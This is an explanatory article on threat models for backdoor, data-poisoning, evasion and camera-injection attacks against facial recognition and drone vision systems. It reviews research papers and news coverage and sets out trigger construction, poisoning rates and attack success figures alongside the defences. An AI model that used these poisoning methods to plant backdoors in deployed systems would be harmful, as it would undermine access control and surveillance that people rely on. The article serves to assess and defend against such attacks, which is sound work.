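# Threat models behind defences against manipulated data in facial recognition and autonomous drones

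## What a threat model is and how manipulated data changes a vision model

Facial recognition systems and many autonomous drones depend on computer vision models, which are programs that learn from large collections of example images how to answer questions about a picture, such as whose face it shows or where the landing pad is. An attacker may be able to change the answers by altering the example images or by altering the pictures given to the finished model. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study both kinds of attack. Their papers, and the grant announcements and official guidance that draw on them, usually open with a story of harm, such as an impostor passing a face check, a camera system missing a wanted man, or a drone crashing. Whether a proposed defence would prevent the harm depends on details that these openings tend to omit, chiefly what the attacker can access.

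### Goal, knowledge, capabilities

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three parts and separates what the attacker knows from what the attacker can change. For example, an attacker who has seen a company's training images may still have no way to add one.

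The usual reference for attackers' goals is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It separates attacks on availability, attacks on integrity, and attacks on privacy, which extract information about the training data or the model. An availability attack spoils the system for everybody, as when a face-recognition gate starts to reject half the staff. Vassilev and colleagues observe that routine performance monitoring usually exposes this sort of poisoning. An integrity attack produces a wrong answer only where the attacker wants one, so the gate still works for the staff and can pass the same monitoring. Availability and integrity here refer to the model, not to the machine that uses it. If a drone crashes because its model misread one specially marked landing pad, that counts as an integrity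 attack, even though the crash leaves the drone unusable.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, also distinguishes attackers who need one particular wrong answer from those who need any wrong answer. In face recognition, an attacker impersonating somebody else needs a specific error, because the system must accept him as that person. An attacker escaping recognition only needs the system to fail to match him to his own record. Technical papers often call this dodging, as in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021).

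An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model's design and its parameters, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one. Cinà and colleagues point out that most black-box poisoning attacks still assume the attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate model and prepare the attack on it, in the hope that it will also work on the target. Some attacks also work only if the attacker knows in advance which image the model will be given.

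Most cases depend on the attacker's capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the images given to the trained model, as well as the ability to query the model. They also record whether the attacker can label the training images or must accept labels assigned by others.

### How a model learns, and how a backdoor gets in

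To build a model that names the employee in a photograph, for example, a developer collects photographs and labels each with the right name. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer runs the photographs through the model in small batches, computes how far its answers are from the labels, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the goal is to find weights ω for which F(ω, X) ≈ Y, where F is the model, X the images and Y the labels. The developer then tests the model on photographs kept out of training.

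Training does not distinguish relevant patterns from irrelevant ones. If one employee wears a red lanyard in all his photographs and nobody else does, the model may well learn to identify him by the lanyard. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding, altering or relabelling training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The most important variety here is the backdoor, a hidden rule learned in training that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, is present. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first such attack, BadNets, to Gu and colleagues in 2017.

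Suppose an attacker picks yellow-rimmed spectacles as his trigger and employee 17 as his target. He takes some of the training photographs, showing many different people, adds the spectacles to each face, and changes each label to "employee 17". The developer, unaware of this, trains the model as usual. The faces and backgrounds in the altered photographs vary, and the obvious thing they share is the spectacles, so the easiest way to reduce the error on them is to tie the spectacles to employee 17. The model also learns the normal cues, which still work on all the other photographs. No photograph in the test set contains the spectacles, so the model gets normal test scores and the company puts it into service. When someone later wears yellow-rimmed spectacles in front of the camera, the model identifies them as employee 17.

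The stamping itself is simple arithmetic. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), write it in a form equivalent to this:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊗ x + α · M ⊗ T + (1 − α) · M ⊗ x

Here x is the original image, x′ the stamped one and T the trigger pattern. M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, and ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, only the first term remains, so the pixel is unchanged. Where the mask is 1, the new pixel is a mixture, αT + (1 − α)x. The number α sets the trigger's opacity, from invisible at 0 to fully opaque at 1. For example, if a pixel has brightness 200 in the original image, the trigger has brightness 40 there and α is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 200 = 160. A mask with a small block of ones produces a patch that looks like a sticker.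 A mask of ones everywhere, with a low α, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, which a person checking the data is more likely to miss.

The formula does not cover every trigger. Some attackers warp the image slightly, which no fixed pattern T can reproduce. Others photograph people wearing the trigger object instead of editing images. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and they remain plausible, for instance because the trigger appears only on pictures of the target class. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the more realistic assumption, and add that clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned images.

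*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of three figures that describe how well a backdoor works. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants.

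In an example with invented numbers, the company has 10,000 training photographs of 100 employees, and the attacker stamps and relabels 200 of them, so the poisoning rate is 2%. The developer tests the trained model on 1,000 untouched photographs, ten per employee, and it identifies 970 correctly, for a clean accuracy of 97%. Without the poison it would have identified 974, and a drop of 0.4 percentage points is too small to alarm anyone. The attacker then stamps his spectacles on the 990 test photographs that do not show employee 17, and the model identifies 891 of them as employee 17, for an attack success rate of 90%.

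Small differences in counting can shift these figures. If the attacker had added 200 photographs instead of altering existing ones, some researchers would divide by the original 10,000 and others by 10,200. The difference hardly matters at 2%, but 5,000 added photographs would be 50% by the first method and 33% by the second. The example also left out pictures of employee 17, which a strict reading of the formula in Abbasi and colleagues would include. Including them changes little when there are a hundred possible names, but they could make up half the count when there are only two possible answers. For a model that locates objects instead of naming faces, the experimenters choose which misbehaviour counts as success, such as a missed detection, so the definition can differ between papers.

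Cinà and colleagues describe three arrangements through which an attacker can reach the training process. A developer may train a model from scratch on images from outside sources, download a finished model and fine-tune it (train it a little further on his own task), or hand his images to a contractor who does all the training. In the last arrangement, the contractor can install the backdoor himself, and the developer could inspect every image he supplied without finding anything wrong.

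### Attacks that leave training alone

An input attack, often called evasion in the technical literature, manipulates the picture a trained model receives and leaves the training untouched. The attacker looks for a change, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, that moves the picture across one of the model's existing decision boundaries. Attackers with white-box access can calculate how to change each pixel to favour the answer they want, then make many small changes in that direction. Without such access, they can try many variants and watch the answers, or work out the change on a substitute model. Outside the laboratory, they need a pattern that they can print or wear and that still works when the distance, angle and light change.

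Eyeglass frames appear in research on both input attacks and poisoning attacks, which causes a good deal of confusion. Vassilev and colleagues describe an input attack in which Sharif and colleagues misled a face-recognition system with printed frames. Abbasi and colleagues describe a poisoning attack by Chen and colleagues in which eyeglass-like frames serve as the trigger. The two kinds of frames might look much the same in a photograph, but the printed frames need a pattern computed against a model. A poisoner can use almost any distinctive frames, because training gives them their effect, but must first get pictures into the training set. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. So a demonstration that printed frames fool an untouched model is no evidence that anybody can poison one,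 and a buyer can learn little from a successful poisoning experiment about how well an unpoisoned model resists printed frames.

In camera-feed injection, the attacker replaces the live camera stream with prepared video before it reaches the face-recognition software. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, defines the attack as replacing the captured sample before the software extracts features from it. It gives the example of a virtual webcam, a program that poses as a camera, which delivers a deepfake of the victim. CEN contrasts this with a presentation attack, in which someone holds a photo or a mask up to the real camera. In the deepfake case, cleaner training data would not help, because the recognition model may make no mistake when it matches the face in the video to the victim. CEN lists defences against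 the method of injection, which would include a check for virtual cameras, and defences against the injected material, such as a test for synthetic video.

### From a picture to a match, and from a picture to a movement

Unlike the employee-naming model above, a modern face-recognition system is a chain of components. A detector finds the face in the camera frame and marks points such as the eyes, which software uses to crop and straighten the face. Many systems then run a liveness check, also called antispoofing, to test whether the camera has a living person in front of it or a photo, mask or video. Next, a feature extractor turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that two pictures of one person lie close together and pictures of different people lie further apart. At enrolment the system records a person's reference face and stores its embedding. Later it compares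 each new embedding with the stored ones. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) uses cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and a threshold that the score has to reach. A watch-list system of the kind in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* searches many stored faces and returns the most similar one above the threshold. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against facial recognition, points out that checking one person against his own record is the same operation with a database of one. Adding an employee therefore changes the database and not the weights. A backdoor in the extractor has to move embeddings because it cannot directly swap one name for another, but an attacker who can write to the database of enrolled faces may not need a backdoor.

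In a camera-guided drone, the model's output goes to a controller that moves the aircraft. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes two nested loops in drones that follow a person. In the outer loop, a tracking model compares the current frame with an earlier picture of the target and proposes boxes around it, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. The software keeps the box with the highest score. The drone then turns, shifts sideways or changes height to centre the box in the frame, and flies forward or backward to hold the box at its original size. The inner loop keeps the aircraft stable while it carries out these commands. Box size serves as the measure of distance, because a person twice as far away looks half as tall, so a box that shrinks for any reason sends the drone forward. A simple controller in *Learning to Fly* (2026) works directly on measured errors.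 The target's horizontal offset in the image turns the drone, its vertical offset changes the thrust, and the error in distance tilts the drone forward or back. If the target drops out of view, only the stabilising part of the controller stays active.

Landing works similarly. *Precision Landing*, a guide for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes software that calculates a relative position from the beacon's place in the image and the distance to it. Filters then smooth the estimate and can reject readings that do not fit. According to the guide, the drone keeps descending in the final phase even if it loses the target. Each movement also changes the next image. A single misread frame may have no effect, since a filter can discard it and the next frame can correct it, but a persistent error will steer the aircraft. The share of images that a model misreads is therefore a poor guide to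 the share of flights that end badly. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) examines whether a controller should act on every visual estimate immediately or hold back the doubtful ones.

### Questions for every case

These terms make it possible to test whether an attack scenario is plausible. The first question is who gains from the attack and whether they have an easier way to get the same result. Someone who can borrow a badge has little reason to poison a training set. The second question is what the attacker must be able to change: the training images, their labels, the model's weights, the enrolled faces, the scene in front of the camera or the data stream behind it. Many scenarios describe the harm without answering the second question, although the answer usually determines whether the attack is plausible.

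An attack's success rate on stored images with a digitally added trigger measures its effect on the model. The result extends to a face-recognition door lock or a drone only if the trigger still works when filmed by a real camera and the rest of the system passes on the model's error.

The choice of defence follows from these answers. A developer who fears poisoned images can filter the training data or examine the finished model for a hidden trigger, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when he has altered only a little. Adversarial training is one of the better-tested defences against input attacks. The developer adds manipulated images with their correct labels to the training set, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Defending against injection requires protecting the path between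 the camera and the software. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a history of defences against input attacks that researchers tested against weak attackers and stronger attackers later broke, so it matters whether the attacker in a test knew about the defence.

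## An insider who poisons a face-recognition door system

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives a motivating example that has often been repeated. A company replaces its badges with face recognition, as the Chinese internet company Baidu and others were already doing. A member of the team that collects and labels the training photographs slips in pictures of people wearing a particular pair of glasses, labelled with the name of an employee who has access to most rooms. Once the company has trained its model on these photographs, anyone wearing those glasses can walk in as that employee.

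The attacker has not seen the model's design or the genuine training images, and he cannot interfere with the training itself. Chen and colleagues described these as the weakest assumptions in the poisoning literature of the time, when other researchers often let the attacker supply about 20% of the training set. He can, however, add photographs under any name he likes without anybody checking them. The scenario also assumes that the company trains the model on its own staff, so that the privileged employee's name is one of the answers the model can give.

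### Five images, or about fifty

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on about 600,000 YouTube video frames of 1,283 people. They trained a nine-layer network called DeepID to name the people, and counted an answer only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85.

The simplest attack involved no glasses. The attacker takes one photograph of a face, makes five copies with faint random noise, and labels them with somebody else's name. In ten repetitions, the trained model gave the false name every time. But the test pictures were the same photograph, either unchanged or with new noise of at most 5 brightness levels out of 255. A door camera takes a new picture each time, in a different pose and light. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can memorise a photograph, but much weaker evidence that a door system would admit the person in it.

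For the glasses, they pasted a picture of sunglasses or reading glasses onto photographs of randomly chosen people and labelled them all with the target's name. With 57 such images, the model misidentified around 90% of faces with medium-sized pasted glasses as the target. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, against 97.83% for an unpoisoned model, and a different pair of glasses never set off the backdoor. To hide the poison better, they faded the glasses to 20% opacity in the training images and used them at full opacity only at test time. Purple sunglasses still needed only 57 images. Large black-framed glasses had a success rate of 7.25% with the same number, and it took 577 images for every pattern to pass 90%.

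These poisoning rates are tiny. Five images in 600,000 are about 0.0008%, and 57 are just under 0.01%. However, it is debatable which total to use. Some people had far more frames than others, so the training program drew 90 images per person in each pass through the data, or 115,470 in all, and 57 images are 0.05% of that total. The larger amounts that Chen and colleagues tried, 115, 577 and 1,154 images, are almost exactly 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of a pass, so the team probably chose them as shares of a pass rather than of the whole collection.

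Averaging the poisoning rate over everybody also hides that all 57 poisoned images carry one person's name. The average person had about 470 images, so roughly one picture in nine in the target's folder would show a stranger, however faint the glasses are. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of screening the data. Counting the images under each name didn't help because the counts were already uneven, and discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poison. A suspicious colleague could simply open the folder and check whether the faces belong to one person.

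They also tried starting from VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained on clean faces, and retraining only its last layer on the poisoned data. The faded purple sunglasses then needed 1,154 images to reach 95%, but one faint random pattern worked almost perfectly with 11 images.

### Putting real glasses on real people

In all of those tests, software pasted the glasses onto the photographs. To test real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing black sunglasses and then red-framed reading glasses. They tested one friend at a time and used the pictures of the other four as poison, so the test face was never in the training data. With faded glasses, edited images alone were not enough. The attacker had to combine as many as 180 of them with 20 photographs of people wearing the real pair.

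With the sunglasses, two friends reached 100% success after 40 poisoned images, but the other three had not reached it after 200. The reading glasses did worse. After 80 poisoned images, every friend had a success rate of at least 20%, or one of the five test pictures per person. Leaving the glasses fully opaque in the training images gave better results, often with 20 to 40 images. Chen and colleagues considered the threat severe because every wearer had at least one angle that worked. That is fair, but an intruder has to find that angle while standing in the entrance. The figures usually quoted from the paper (about 50 images, over 90% success) are for glasses pasted onto photos rather than worn.

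Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called these physical results mixed and ran a larger test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. (In a US Army example, the trigger is a ball cap, and the wearer wants to escape recognition.) They adapted three ready-made face networks to identify the ten volunteers. With poison making up 25% of the training data, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on two of the networks with every object except the earrings. On the third, it succeeded 81% of the time with white tape. Several poisoned networks lost up to ten percentage points of accuracy on clean images, which an attentive developer might notice.

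The earrings failed because the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face and little on its edge. On two of the networks their success rate was 58% and 69%, and on the third, where it reached 85%, clean accuracy fell to 63%. An insider therefore cannot use just any discreet object, because it has to sit near the middle of the face, where a guard also looks.

Wenger and colleagues needed poisoned images to make up 15% to 25% of the training data for reliable results. They had only about 430 clean photographs, so that meant roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. The 2017 experiments used a similar number of poisoned images in a collection more than a thousand times larger. Almost all the evidence on whether real objects work when only 0.01% of a large collection is poisoned comes from the five friends.

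The attacker in this experiment could also photograph people from the training set wearing the object. In an office, he would need to persuade colleagues to pose in a bandana. He may not have to, because Wenger and colleagues found that real objects could activate a backdoor even when the objects in the training images had only been pasted in, and that poisoning the pictures of only some of the ten volunteers could be enough.

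Four well-known defences failed in the tests. All four assume that poisoned pictures produce unusual activity inside the model, but pictures of people in ordinary sunglasses mostly did not.

In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) present a defence designed for this sort of trigger. It examines the finished model and needs no poisoned images. For each name the model can give, a program computes a smudge of pixels that makes the model more likely to give that name to clean faces. It then searches a collection of hats, sunglasses, moustaches, bow ties and masks for the object that most resembles the smudge, pastes it onto clean faces, and counts how many the model misidentifies. On 50 poisoned models, an object of the right type and colour was among the top five candidates 74% of the time, against 56% for a search that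 tries every object in many positions.

Telling a poisoned model from a clean one was harder. At the threshold Raj and colleagues report, the method flagged 94% of poisoned models but also half of the clean ones. They suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental backdoors, which are accessories that happen to make a clean model favour a particular name. Even if they are right, a company that tests a clean model this way has a 50% chance of wrongly accusing its data team of poisoning it.

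### When the door compares embeddings

All of these experiments use a model that chooses from a fixed list of names. A company with an embedding-based system usually buys an extractor already trained on the faces of people outside the company. An insider on the company's data team then has no training set to poison, and the extractor has no label for the privileged employee. At most he could store his own face under her name in the enrolment database, and he would not need to wear glasses for that attack to work.

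Researchers have nonetheless applied this scenario to these systems. *Machine Learning 102*, a demonstration by the security consultancy NCC Group, poisons a small model that compares an identity photograph with a live picture, and likens the set-up to a US airport security trial in Detroit and Atlanta. The largest study is *SoK* by Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference on secure machine learning. They object that most earlier work used fixed lists of names and tested components one at a time.

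The nearest equivalent to the 2017 story would be a master face backdoor, a trigger that makes its wearer match people who enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues tried to create one by poisoning the data and, in one version, also altering the training procedure. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest on the models that had learned their ordinary task least well.

Le Roux and colleagues had far more success with an accomplice. The attacker adds a trigger to training photographs of many different people and labels them all as one person in the training set. The extractor learns to place any face with the trigger in one small region of the embedding space. No employee has a record there until the accomplice enrols wearing the trigger. From then on, anyone with the trigger lands close to the accomplice's record, so the system identifies them as the accomplice and opens the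 door. Le Roux and colleagues did this with poisoned data alone, whereas earlier researchers had managed it only by controlling the training procedure too.

The researchers built 20 pipelines from two face detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors, and tried 15 attack scenarios, tampering with at most one component each time. When the poisoned components were tested on their own, the trigger worked up to 99.6% of the time on detectors, up to 100% on liveness checks, and close to 100% on extractors when the attacker could choose the labels.

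An intruder has to get past every component in turn. Le Roux and colleagues therefore calculate a survival rate:

survival rate = share of triggered faces detected × share of those accepted as live × share of the remaining pairs that match

Each pair consists of two different people who both carry the trigger. For an extractor poisoned with a small square patch, the figures in one pipeline were 99.0%, 20.5% and 97.8%, which multiply to 19.8%. The extractor almost always made the match, but the liveness check, which was not poisoned, had already rejected about four out of five faces. The table gives the best result for each kind of trigger in that pipeline.

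| Poisoned component | Trigger | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that misplaces the eyes and mouth | Coloured square on the face | 29.4% |
| Detector that misplaces the eyes and mouth | Stripes over the face | 93.4% |
| Detector that sees a face in a pattern | Bordered square | 58.1% |
| Detector that sees a face in a pattern | Striped square | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Small random patch | 1.2% |
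| Liveness check | Patch optimised against the network | 0.2% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Stripes over the face | 82.5% |
| Extractor | Small random patch | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Patterned mask | 19.7% |
| Extractor | Stripes over the face | 71.3% |
| None | Mask pattern optimised on other extractors | 23.6% |

Attacks on the detector succeed in two ways. In the first, the attacker rotates the marked positions of the eyes, nose and mouth by 30 degrees in the poisoned training data. The trained detector makes the same error whenever the trigger is present, so the software straightens the face wrongly and the extractor receives a crooked crop unlike anything in its own training data. Crooked crops of different people then match each other. In the second, the detector identifies a printed pattern as a face. If the accomplice and the attacker both show the pattern,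 the system is more or less comparing the pattern with itself.

Stripes were the most effective trigger for every component, partly for reasons unrelated to backdoors. In the test of the poisoned liveness check, the clean extractor matched 89.6% of the pairs of different people with stripes over their faces. In the test of the poisoned extractor, the clean liveness check accepted 79.4% of striped faces. Multiplying these rates by the detection rate of 94.2% gives a success rate of about 67% with no poisoned component, against 71.3% with a poisoned extractor. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different photographs, but it suggests that poisoning the extractor added little. With the small patch, poisoning the extractor clearly made a difference, but the liveness check then stopped most of the attempts.

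Le Roux and colleagues list a false rejection rate of 96% for the live faces of honest users at the unpoisoned liveness check. This may be an acceptance rate, because the same network had an error rate of 2.8% on its own test data.

Adding a module to reject poor-quality pictures before the liveness check did not reliably help. The survival rate of the stripes fell to 29.8%, but that of the small patch rose from about 20% to 51.3%, because the liveness check accepted many more of the patched faces that passed the quality module.

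They also tried the attack in front of a webcam. The pattern that a poisoned detector takes for a face worked when printed on a sheet of white paper, with a survival rate above 95% when both people showed it. The trigger for misplaced eyes and mouths worked only intermittently. For the extractor, they held up a beige sticky note and trained the backdoor on 20 photographs of it. Ten people took part over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of pictures taken on the same day and about 20% for pairs from different days. The lower figure is the relevant one because an accomplice would normally enrol well before the attacker arrives, but a door that allows repeated attempts could still be at risk. The note stopped working if a hand covered two of its sides or somebody drew a large circle on it.

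### How much poison, and a way to remove it

Le Roux and colleagues normally poisoned 5% of the extractor's training data. When they lowered the rate to 0.05%, the attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, but at 0.01% it succeeded only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time. They trained in batches of 1,024 images, so 0.05% means about one poisoned image in every two batches and 0.01% means about one in every ten. They think the extractor forgets the trigger between appearances at the lower rate. In a collection of five million faces, a rate of 0.05% would require 2,500 altered pictures under a single name. Le Roux and colleagues therefore advise developers to train on many identities and limit the number of pictures per identity.

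The defence, Early Identity Pruning, also relies on the poisoned images being concentrated under one name. A trigger is easier to learn than a face, so the extractor learns to classify the poisoned identity correctly sooner than the clean ones. The program keeps a running score for each identity and, every 500 batches, deletes the one with the best score, until it has deleted ten. On all five extractor designs, this removed the poisoned identity early enough for the model to unlearn the backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell to zero by about the 3,000th batch. Deleting about nine clean identities did not noticeably harm accuracy.

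This defence takes little effort, and the developer does not need to know the trigger. But it depends on the attacker putting his pictures under one name. In the poisoned-data version of the master face attack, the attacker scatters triggered pictures over random names, so deleting ten identities would leave most of the poison in place. The resulting backdoors failed at their original purpose, but when both people being compared wore the trigger, the extractors alone matched them between 95.5% and 100% of the time.

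### What the accomplice is for

In the 2017 scenario, the system identifies the intruder as a privileged employee who knows nothing about the attack. If the intruder uses an accomplice instead, the system identifies him as the accomplice, so he gets only the accomplice's access and the door's log records the accomplice's name. An accomplice willing to enrol with a sticky note in front of the camera could probably let him in by holding the door open. The plan also needs one person to poison the data where the supplier trains the model and another on the customer's staff.

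The attack lets the accomplice be elsewhere when the door opens, and it lets several people share one record. A supplier may sell the same poisoned extractor to many customers, and the attack would then work wherever the attacker finds a willing employee. The attack makes more sense at a border gate than at an office, because borrowing a passport normally fails there. However, passport photographs seldom show people wearing patterned masks.

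Even with the accomplice in place, poisoning may be unnecessary. The last row of the table comes from a mask pattern in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that was optimised on ordinary extractors. Two people wearing it got through a pipeline with no poisoned components 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than people wearing a patch or mask did when the extractor was poisoned. The pattern is large and conspicuous, but the attacker doesn't need access to the training data.

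Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, also doubted the original story, because they thought it difficult even for an insider to put pictures into a protected training set. They looked for a way to plant the trigger at enrolment without the victim's help. Their attacker replaces the lamps in the room with LEDs that flicker too fast for the eye to see. Many digital cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes. The victim enrols under the lamps and unknowingly stores a striped image of their face. Later the attacker stands under similar lamps and tries to pass as the victim. Given up to three attempts, the attacker succeeded up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% with real lamps and phones.

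This attacker takes over another person's identity. He has to control the lighting both when the victim enrols and later at the door, so the role fits a dishonest facilities manager better than a data clerk. Li and colleagues call this a backdoor attack, but in their face-verification version the attacker manipulates the victim's enrolment record and nobody retrains the model.

Companies can guard against both attacks at the enrolment desk. A clerk who insists on a bare face would stop the accomplice, and a second reference picture taken in another room should expose the stripes. Le Roux and colleagues leave automatic detection of poisoned enrolment records to future work.

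### Poisoning the liveness check

Poisoning the liveness check is a more direct way to impersonate somebody. An attacker holds up a picture of an enrolled employee, the liveness check accepts it as a living person, and an unpoisoned extractor matches it to the employee. The attacker needs no accomplice or special enrolment. By poisoning 10% of the data, Le Roux and colleagues got liveness checks to accept nearly every fake carrying the trigger. However, their survival rates do not cover this case, because they count only pairs in which both people carry the trigger. A trigger such as a patch or a pair of glasses might stop the picture from matching the employee's ordinary record.

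*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack without a visible trigger. The attacker chooses one fake, such as a face displayed on a phone, and uses a neural network to embed its facial features in photographs of living people. The altered photographs look almost unchanged and keep their correct label, "live". A liveness check trained on them learns to associate the chosen fake's features with living people, so it should accept that fake but still reject others.

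On SiW, a public collection of videos of 165 people, the attack reached 100% against two different liveness checks. On another collection, OULU-NPU, the best result was 43%. Iwamatsu and colleagues tested only one trigger image on each collection, so the results don't show whether an attacker could use any employee's picture. They also tested the liveness checks without the face matching that would follow at a door.

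The injection rates are a bigger problem for this scenario. The 100% results required rates of 50% and 60%, and the 43% result required 80%. An insider who can replace half of the photographs has almost complete control of the dataset, and could mislabel the fakes outright if he were less worried about an inspection. Iwamatsu and colleagues argue that the damage would go unnoticed because overall accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy did not fall in one of the 100% cases, but in the other the average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a developer should notice. An attacker who can manipulate the camera feed, as in the Shanghai tax-invoice fraud, doesn't need access to the training data.

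### A filter that the suspect may be running

In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022) designed a defence against an insider who knows the organisation's security systems. He poisons the training data of its face-recognition model so that the model mistakes him for a colleague with higher privileges. He could then take bank details, health records or trade secrets.

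The insider uses a hidden trigger. For each poisoned image, he starts with a photograph of the victim and alters it until the network's internal features for it resemble those for his own face with a patch on it. To a person, the picture still shows the victim, and the label is correct. This makes the poisoning harder to notice than in the 2017 attack, where anyone who opened the folder would have seen strangers. Zelenkova and colleagues write that the attacker needs only the training data, but to compute the alteration he also needs the internal features of the network, or at least of a similar one.

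The BA-BAM defence checks the images before training. A second network, trained on clean and poisoned examples, flags suspicious pictures. BA-BAM adds random noise to the flagged pictures but leaves them in the training set so that the model can still learn something from them. The further a picture lies from the average for that person, the more noise it gets. In the tests, the noise cut the attack success rate from 100% to at most 20%, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

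Whether this would stop the insider depends on who runs it. Zelenkova and colleagues allow that the curator, who assembles the training data, may be deceived by a supplier or may be the attacker himself. They place the filter between the untrusted data and the training, and assume that it runs on a dedicated server such as a cloud server, but they do not settle who administers that server. If the curator does, he can switch off the filter, add his pictures after it has run, or test his poison against it until something passes. The defence can work against a dishonest curator only if somebody else controls both the filter and the training, and he can only submit images. Renting a cloud server does not create that separation, and Zelenkova and colleagues open their paper by warning that outsourced cloud services expose models to backdoors.

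Even when an independent team runs it, the filter looks for the traces that one method of making hidden triggers leaves in the pixels. It was over 99% accurate on fresh images poisoned by the same method. A genuine photograph of a colleague in sunglasses contains no such traces, so the filter has no evident way to catch the poison used by Chen or Wenger and their colleagues.

The test was also very different from a real door system. It used small subsets of a public collection of press photographs, with Colin Powell as the attacker and George W. Bush as the victim. Zelenkova and colleagues poisoned 80% of the attacker's class and chose AlexNet, an old network, because it was the most vulnerable. When all layers could be trained, the attack succeeded every time on AlexNet but only 5.6% to 13.2% of the time on three other networks. Testing a defence on the worst case is reasonable, but it gives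 little indication of how dangerous the attack was to begin with. Even without poison or a patch, the models mistook Powell for Bush in 21% to 31% of pictures, and no company would put such a system on a door. A 20% success rate after filtering may therefore mean that the filter had cancelled the trigger completely.

If a company buys its extractor, the filter would have to run at the supplier, where the extractor is trained. An insider at the company could still tamper with the enrolment records, which BA-BAM does not inspect.

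## A wanted man in a ball cap: escaping military surveillance

A man wanted by an army or police force only needs the surveillance system to fail to match him to his own record, whereas the intruder at the office door needs to be mistaken for a particular colleague. Duke University and the US Army used the wanted man's case in 2019 and 2020 to explain research that the Army had funded. In their example, somebody tampers with a model's training photographs so that the model labels anyone in a black-and-white ball cap as "Frank Smith". The wanted man then puts on such a cap, and the surveillance system identifies him as Frank Smith.

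### How the story grew

Duke Engineering's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the cap as a teaching example and acknowledged that it "may not have the highest of stakes". Its next sentence gave a more serious example, in which hackers use a backdoor to help "bad actors" escape military surveillance. A month later, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* (2020) reused most of the text but omitted the remark about stakes and changed "bad actors" to "a targeted person".

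Journalists then added to the story. *Army Researchers Working to Protect Facial Recognition Software from Hacks* (2020), on Military.com, presented the work as a way to protect the military's own AI from cyberattacks. FedScoop, which covers government technology, wrote of enemies who want to poison the well. Biometric Update's *It’s like The Manchurian Candidate but with brainwashed AIs* replaced Frank Smith with Alan Turing and made the man under the cap the wanted head of a drug cartel.

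The harm grows from one version to the next, but none of them explains who trains the surveillance model, where its photographs come from or how an enemy would reach them. Biometric Update comes closest, describing a hacker who enters the database and turns the cap in a single photo into a trigger. One photo is far fewer than the 57 poisoned images that Chen and colleagues used for pasted glasses. The article also mentions malicious code, although data poisoning adds no code.

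A black-and-white cap is also a poor trigger for a real fugitive, because the system would identify everyone who wore one as Frank Smith. An analyst who saw Frank Smith reported in three cities on the same afternoon would probably check the images. A mask, large sunglasses or the make-up described earlier would be simpler, and none of them requires access to a training set. The backdoor's advantage is that the fugitive can leave his face uncovered. The system finds a clear face and gives it a name, so the operator has no reason to check, and a guard in the street has no reason to suspect a man in a cap.

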